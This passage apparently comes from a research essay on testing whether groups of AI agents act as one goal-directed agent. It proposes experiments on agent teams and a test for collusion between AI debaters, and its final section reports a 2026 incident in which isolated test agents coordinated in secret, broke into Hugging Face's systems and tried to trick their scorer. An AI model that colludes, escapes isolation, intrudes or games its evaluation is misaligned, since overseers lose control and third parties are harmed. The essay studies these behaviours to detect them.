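Most researchers use linear alignment maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any map is allowed, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal activity. The activity then identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can itself compute what the algorithm would have computed.

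Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The alignment maps achieved 100% accuracy on the test of replaced activity even when the language models had random weights and so couldn't do the task. They also found good matches for small trained models that couldn't do the task.

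Sutter and colleagues found that as a model's training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match. This suggests that the map's complexity reflects something about what the network has learned. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues compare the problem of choosing mappings to an older debate about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Early accounts required only a mapping from the system's states to the program's states that preserved the steps between them. Critics argued that such mappings were too easy to find. The philosopher David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts, and the causal relations among them, to match the program's. Geiger and colleagues think the main question is which mappings to allow, and argue that researchers can best approach it by looking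 at generalisation and prediction.

Testing on new cases would catch a mapping that only fits the old ones. It wouldn't exclude the mapping for the faulty voting machine, because that mapping is right in every case. For the machine, the modeller also needs to ask whether assuming the committee is an agent predicts anything that the machine's rule doesn't.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to collective agents. It concerns networks without agents and allows a researcher to redescribe a whole layer at once, whereas Jørgensen and colleagues match each variable in the simple model with a separate set of detailed variables. The objection doesn't affect their result about the actor-critic learner, because its mappings leave every value unchanged, so no calculation can be hidden in them. The risk of hidden calculation is greatest when a modeller merges many members and learns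 the mapping from data.

### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that inferring goals from a system's behaviour and looking for them in its internal states both rest on questionable assumptions. They suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, and modelling it as a property of changing systems with many agents.

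Dennett had a reply to this kind of worry. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a strategy for predicting a system's behaviour: assume that it is rational, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that people are free to adopt this stance toward anything, but that it is an objective matter whether doing so helps them predict what happens.

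One of his examples is a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that. By contrast, assuming that a chess computer wants to win helps us predict its moves without knowing anything about its circuits.

A constant utility fails Dennett's test because it predicts nothing. The faulty voting machine fails for the same reason as the lectern, because we learn nothing new by calling the committee an agent. The models of the thermometer do better because each predicts that something will change when circumstances do.

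Dennett's reply only partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard. It gives an objective way to reject a bad description, but two different descriptions may predict equally well. Dennett accepted that there may then be no further fact about which is right. This matters little if both descriptions lead to the same predictions for every possible situation. If their predictions differ for a situation nobody has tested, as with the two countries that may or may not be a secret bloc, the modeller needs another experiment.

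### Groups with beliefs and aims

Some philosophers think predictable behaviour isn't enough to make a group an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say a group agent must have representations of how things are, motivations about how they should be, and a capacity to process both and act on them. The members need not share the group's beliefs or desires.

Majority voting can prevent a group from meeting these requirements. Suppose a clinic's three directors agree that it should buy a scanner if and only if the scanner is affordable and needed.

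| | Affordable? | Needed? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carol | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but one majority holds that the scanner is affordable, another that it is needed, and another that the clinic shouldn't buy it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure always produces complete and consistent group judgements on such questions if it accepts whatever consistent views the members hold, gives each member the same influence and treats every question in the same way.

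The directors could avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether the scanner is affordable and whether it is needed, and letting those two results decide whether to buy it. The clinic would then buy the scanner even though two of its three directors oppose buying it. This is one reason List and Pettit think a group's attitudes can't simply be inferred from its members' attitudes.

If the directors vote on all three questions, a behavioural test might still count them as an agent. A model that contains only the purchase could correctly predict that the clinic buys a scanner whenever at least two directors want one. By List and Pettit's standards, the test would then be wrong to count the group as an agent, because the group's beliefs contradict each other.

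A defender of the behavioural test can reply that the contradiction will show up in a model with more decisions. Suppose the clinic sets money aside whenever the directors judge a scanner affordable and trains staff whenever they judge it needed. It will then save and train for a scanner that it refuses to buy. No agent that valued the savings and training only as preparation for the scanner would do this, so the clinic can't be described as such an agent in the larger model. A contradiction that never affected what the clinic did would be irrelevant to predicting its behaviour.

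The behavioural test can also exclude groups that List and Pettit would include. A company with consistent beliefs and clear aims may still make mistakes, so a model that assumes best responses will sometimes mispredict what it does. Jørgensen and colleagues can handle some of these cases with a rationality relation that permits near-best choices, but a looser relation also makes it easier for other groups to qualify.

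### Shared intention

Michael Bratman's account in *Shared Agency* (2014) starts from the intentions of individuals. Roughly, two people share an intention to paint a house together if each intends that they paint it together, each intends to do so through plans that fit together, and both know all this. If one is determined to paint the whole house red and the other to paint it all blue, their plans don't fit together.

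By this standard, the behavioural test is too broad. Neither the baker nor the plumber knows that the other exists, so they can't share an intention. The actor and the critic don't share an intention to get clicks either.

It also excludes too much. Two friends may share an intention to have lunch together but be unable to contact each other. If two cafés are equally good, the friends may go to different ones, like first movers who face a tie, so a model that treats them as a single agent fails.

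Jørgensen and colleagues say that there may be more to agency than rational, goal-driven behaviour. They treat such behaviour as a starting point for a definition that works for both individuals and groups. This approach is reasonable if the aim is prediction. If a group of moderation bots is steadily changing users' political views, a regulator needs to know how the group will respond to a new rule, whether or not the bots share an intention. The approach is less satisfactory if the regulator also wants to know who is responsible, because two groups can behave alike for very different reasons.

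Shared intentions can also help predict behavior. Bratman expects people who act together to be disposed to help each other when needed. If one painter's ladder breaks, a partner will probably lend her another, whereas someone who merely happens to be painting the other half of the house may not. To detect this difference, an experimenter has to interfere with one member and watch how the rest respond. The mappings in Jørgensen and colleagues' example of two players with the same payoff leave out this kind of test.

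## Can the test be run on groups of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text, chooses actions and sees the results. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their criterion to find out when a group of such agents, each with its own instructions and objectives, acts like a single agent with a coherent goal. They sketch some applications but report no experiment on language models, and nobody seems to have published one since.

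The closest study, *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026), tests which messages lead an agent to break a rule. Chidichimo deleted messages from agents' conversations and had the agents decide again. In 1,670 constructed conversations, deleting a few well-chosen messages cut violations from 93% to 6%. Experimenters can therefore intervene on groups of language models and measure the result. But deleting a message changes what an agent has read, but not the consequences of its actions, so this method can identify the messages behind a decision without showing whether the group has a goal.

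### A test on three agents

The following design is not in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper. Three agents maintain a piece of software. Each has its own list of faults to fix and is instructed to get the highest score it can. Every hour, each agent chooses between two kinds of work without seeing what the others choose. Fixing faults adds 4 points to its own score. Improving a tool that all three use adds 2 points to each agent's score, or 6 in total.

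The object-level variables are the three choices and the three scores. The mechanism variables are the agents' decision rules and the points that each kind of work adds to each score. The experimenter changes the points. The detailed model includes the messages that the agents can send each other between hours. The coarse model leaves out the messages and combines the three choices into one decision.

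The experimenter can state the new points in the agents' instructions or let the agents learn them from their scores. Stating them is quicker, but the wording may hint at what she wants. If the agents learn from their scores, one that carries on as before may not have noticed the change. Either way, she should use fresh agents for each condition, so that they remember nothing from the last one, and check that each agent on its own can work out what a choice is worth.

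She then compares three models of the team. In the first two, the agents are separate and each plays a best response to the others. Each agent wants the highest score for itself in the first model and the highest total in the second. In the third, one agent makes all three choices and wants the highest total.

| Points from an hour on the tool (own score / each colleague's) | Separate agents, own score | Separate agents, total score | One agent, total score |
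|---|---|---|---|
| *Used for fitting:* 1 / 1 | faults | faults | faults |
| 2 / 2 | faults | tool | tool |
| 5 / 5 | tool | tool | tool |
| *Held out:* 0 / 3 | faults | tool | tool |
| 5 / 5, but only if all three work on it, after a period when all fixed faults | faults | faults | tool |

The experimenter uses the first three conditions to choose the models' details, then writes down what the models predict for the last two conditions before running those. Suppose the team improves the tool in the second and third conditions but not in the first. The agents may want the highest total, or each may care only about its own score but overrate the tool, counting every point from it as three. The fourth condition separates these explanations because improving the tool there adds nothing to an agent's own score but adds 6 points for its colleagues. An agent that cares only about its own score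 would fix faults, even if it overrates the tool, while an agent that wants the highest total would improve the tool.

The last condition tests whether a team with a shared goal acts as one agent. The team gets 45 points an hour if all three agents work on the tool (15 from each agent's work) and 12 if all three fix faults. But if only one agent switches to the tool, its work there achieves nothing and the total falls to 8. Separate agents that take each other's choices as given therefore keep fixing faults, while a single agent would move all three to the tool.

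Real agents might use their messages to agree to switch together. This would count as evidence of collective agency, because the criterion concerns only what the group does. The experimenter could then block the messages to see whether the team can still switch together without them. She must also fix the translation between the models in advance, so that a change in the points changes the single agent's payoffs by the same amount. A translation fitted afterwards could make almost any behaviour look like that of one agent.

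### How the number of interventions grows

In a team of n agents, each agent's work can affect every agent's score, including its own, so there are n² effects to change. Language models don't always make the same choice in the same situation, so the experimenter needs about 100 runs of each condition to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often the team makes a given choice. If she changes one effect at a time and also runs the original condition, she needs 1,000 runs for three agents and 10,100 for ten.

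Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause if another cause would produce the same effect without it. In some of Chidichimo's conversations, either of two messages was enough to make the agent break the rule. Deleting only the most influential message left violations at 81%, but deleting the messages his method selected reduced them to 7%. In the three-agent test, the team may likewise respond only when several effects change together.

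Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, even if each effect has only two possible values. The experimenter may also not know which agents belong to the suspected group.

| Agents | Effects | Combinations of effects | Possible groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | about 10³⁰ | 1,013 |
| 20 | 400 | about 10¹²⁰ | 1,048,555 |

If the agents are interchangeable copies with the same instructions, the tester needs to vary only two numbers for a team of any size: how much an hour on the tool adds to the worker's own score and how much it adds to a colleague's. This doesn't work for teams with specialised roles. Another option is to test a random sample of combinations of values, as Jørgensen and colleagues did with taxes on 1,000 citizens, but the sample may miss the few conditions that distinguish the models.

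Chidichimo's solution is to shortlist at most eight messages and test every combination of them. If the budget for this search is fixed, the number of model evaluations grows only in proportion to the total number of messages. A shortlist of effects could save as much work if it included the effects that matter.

### Imperfect choices, cycles and large policy spaces

Language models make mistakes, so a model that requires exact best responses will fail for almost any team. A rationality relation can permit near-best choices, but a wide margin makes the test less informative. For example, when the tool adds 2 points to each score, an agent that cares only about its own score loses 2 points for each hour it spends improving the tool, and a team that wants the highest total loses 2 points for each hour a member spends on faults. If the experimenter tolerates losses of 2 points per choice, the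 self-interested model and the team model both permit either kind of work.

She can reduce this problem by making the differences in points larger. Suppose an hour on the tool adds nothing to the worker's score and 10 points to each colleague's. A selfish agent then loses 4 points by improving the tool, and the team loses 16 if the worker ignores it. The two models make different predictions even with a margin of 3 points.

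A harder problem is that the agents may never settle on stable decision rules. Jørgensen and colleagues model equilibria, but they acknowledge that agents that learn together can cycle instead. Suppose one agent writes two modules of a program and takes a shortcut in one, while another agent inspects one module. The inspector checks the module that had the last shortcut, and the writer then moves the shortcut to the other module. If they take turns responding, they go through all four combinations and start again.

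Over a whole cycle, each agent chooses each module half the time, which is also what the game's equilibrium predicts if a shortcut matters equally in both modules. If catching a shortcut in module A becomes worth twice as much to the inspector as catching one in module B, then in the new equilibrium the writer takes the shortcut in A only a third of the time. But agents that just respond to each other's last choice go on as before, so the writer still chooses A half the time. The equilibrium model therefore matches the original frequencies exactly but predicts the wrong frequency for the writer after the intervention.

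The experimenter should therefore record the order of the choices as well as their averages. If she finds a cycle, she could treat each agent's way of responding to the last move as its decision rule, since this stays the same. This gives her a stable model of the pair, but the model no longer describes two agents playing best responses to each other's whole policies.

The number of possible decision rules is another obstacle. If a choice between two actions depended on only ten yes-or-no facts, there would be 1,024 situations and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, even excluding rules that randomise. A language model may read thousands of words before it acts, so the number of rules would be far larger.

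Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using empirical game-theoretic analysis to deal with this. Researchers treat each complete policy as a single move in a simpler game, which they expand and refine as they go. In the three-agent test, the policies might be "always fix faults", "always improve the tool", "do what most agents did last hour" and "do what the coordinator asks". Three agents can combine these in 64 ways, or 20 if the agents are interchangeable. The experimenter runs each combination, records the average scores and looks for equilibria. If the policies don't depend on the points, she can use the same records to calculate scores for new point values without running the agents again.

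The result depends on which policies she includes. If she leaves out the one that lets the team coordinate, she won't find the team's best plan. She also can't learn from the analysis whether the real agents would adopt the best responses it identifies, so she still has to run the agents under the held-out conditions.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

A team may resemble a single agent only partly, and a graded measure could show how closely. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define such a measure for a single system. It compares how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour with how well random guessing does:

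goal-directedness = average of log π(action | observation) − log(1/k)

Here k is the number of possible actions and π is a model policy for a system with that goal. For each level of success the system could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. They then set π to whichever of these policies best predicts the behaviour.

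In their example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model policy does the same, and the average log-probability of its predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the goal of avoiding cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving such cases a negative score would be a simple fix.

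The measure was also tested on small grids where a program has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The score fell as the program's moves became more random. It also fell as the goal area grew, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it.

The measure could be extended to the three-agent team by treating the agents' choices as decisions of one agent. Suppose an hour on the tool always adds 2 points to the worker's own score. In half the runs it also adds 2 points to each colleague's score, and in the other half it adds nothing to theirs. Choosing the tool is therefore 2 points better for the total in the first condition and 2 points worse in the second. If each agent makes the better choice for the total with probability 0.8, the measure gives the goal of a high total a score of 0.19 per choice, or 0.58 for the team out of a possible 2.08.

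The goal of a high score for oneself gets a 0 on the measure because it makes the same prediction in both conditions, while the agents choose the tool 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. If the experimenter had run only the first condition, both goals would have gotten 0.19, because the agents' choices also fit a wish to keep their own scores low. Even with both conditions, the measure can't distinguish one agent from separate agents that all want a high total, so the experimenter still needs the condition in which the tool works only if everyone switches.

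The score also depends on the variables she chooses. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy that never randomises has the maximum score relative to its own actions, so measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be pointless. Their measure covers only the situations in which the system actually operates. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish real goals from ones that merely fit those situations, but leave this to future work.

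A team can also do badly because its members lack the necessary skills. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (April 2025), Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues separate skill from effort by testing whether a model uses the abilities it has. For example, a model that adds up prices correctly when asked, but guesses the total when planning a trip on a budget, would not be fully goal-directed. They found that most models were not fully goal-directed on four main tasks that require combining several abilities. The study doesn't cover the more capable models released since.

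The same idea would help with teams. If three agents miss the chance to earn 45 points an hour, the experimenter could ask each of them separately to find the best plan for the team. If they all find it, the team failed because it lacked coordination or motivation.

### Testing debaters for collusion

A test for collective agency could also reveal whether AI systems in a debate are colluding. Suppose an experimenter checks that one debater can find a particular mistake when working alone, then plants that mistake in the other debater's argument. Pointing it out takes effort worth 1 point and earns a bonus of 5 points. The experimenter varies where the bonus comes from.

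| Source of the bonus | Opponents | A pair that wants the highest total | Debaters that ignore points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other debater's score | point it out | stay silent | stay silent |
| The experimenter | point it out | point it out | stay silent |

If the bonus comes out of the other debater's score, it adds nothing to a colluding pair's total, and the pair loses 1 point for the effort. If the experimenter provides the bonus instead, the pair gains 4 points overall. A pair that stays silent in the first case and speaks up in the second is therefore behaving like one agent that wants the highest total.

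This works only if the debaters behave as they would outside the test. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may behave well when doing so serves those goals. Colluding debaters that recognised the test could point out the mistake in both cases.

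### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

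The records contain a lot of evidence of coordination. Agents divided up the work, passed on assignments and developed rules for pausing or vetoing projects. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Some agents risked ruining their own chances of passing by running experiments to get information for the others. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

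But separate agents with similar aims could have done much of this. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they all aimed to trick the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An agent whose only aim was to pass its own task had good reason to join in.

Many of the agents' sacrifices are weaker evidence of a collective goal than they seem, because the agents gave up little. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. In the three-agent test, this is like reducing the value of fixing faults to zero, so that even a selfish agent loses nothing by helping. Another agent called off a risky experiment because it judged the danger to its own task too great for the likely benefit. Agents also ignored holds and overwrote each other's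 work.

METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and an OpenAI researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That might make them act as one agent in many situations, or only make each one respond to requests. We can't tell which from the records, because nobody varied the consequences of helping while the agents were running.

One event came close to an experiment. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The attack may have depended on the coordinators, but it had also produced nothing useful about the scorer, so the remaining agents had a reason to give up whether or not they were acting as one agent.

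A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. For example, an experimenter could give a new group of agents harmless tasks in a sealed environment and tell half of them that they had already passed. Those that cared only about their own results would then stop helping, while members of a team that wanted everyone to pass would continue. To distinguish a single agent from separate agents that want to help each other, the experiment would also need a condition in which a new plan worked only if many agents switched to it together.

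Another experiment could test what goal the agents had. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have passed long before the attack. If an experimenter told the agents at the start that there was no check, agents that only wanted to pass would submit their answers and stop. Continued attempts to gain access would suggest that they had another goal.

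METR couldn't run such experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers. METR relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the existing records, which comprise more than a thousand very long transcripts, and cautions that the analysing agents' summaries may exaggerate how well the group coordinated.
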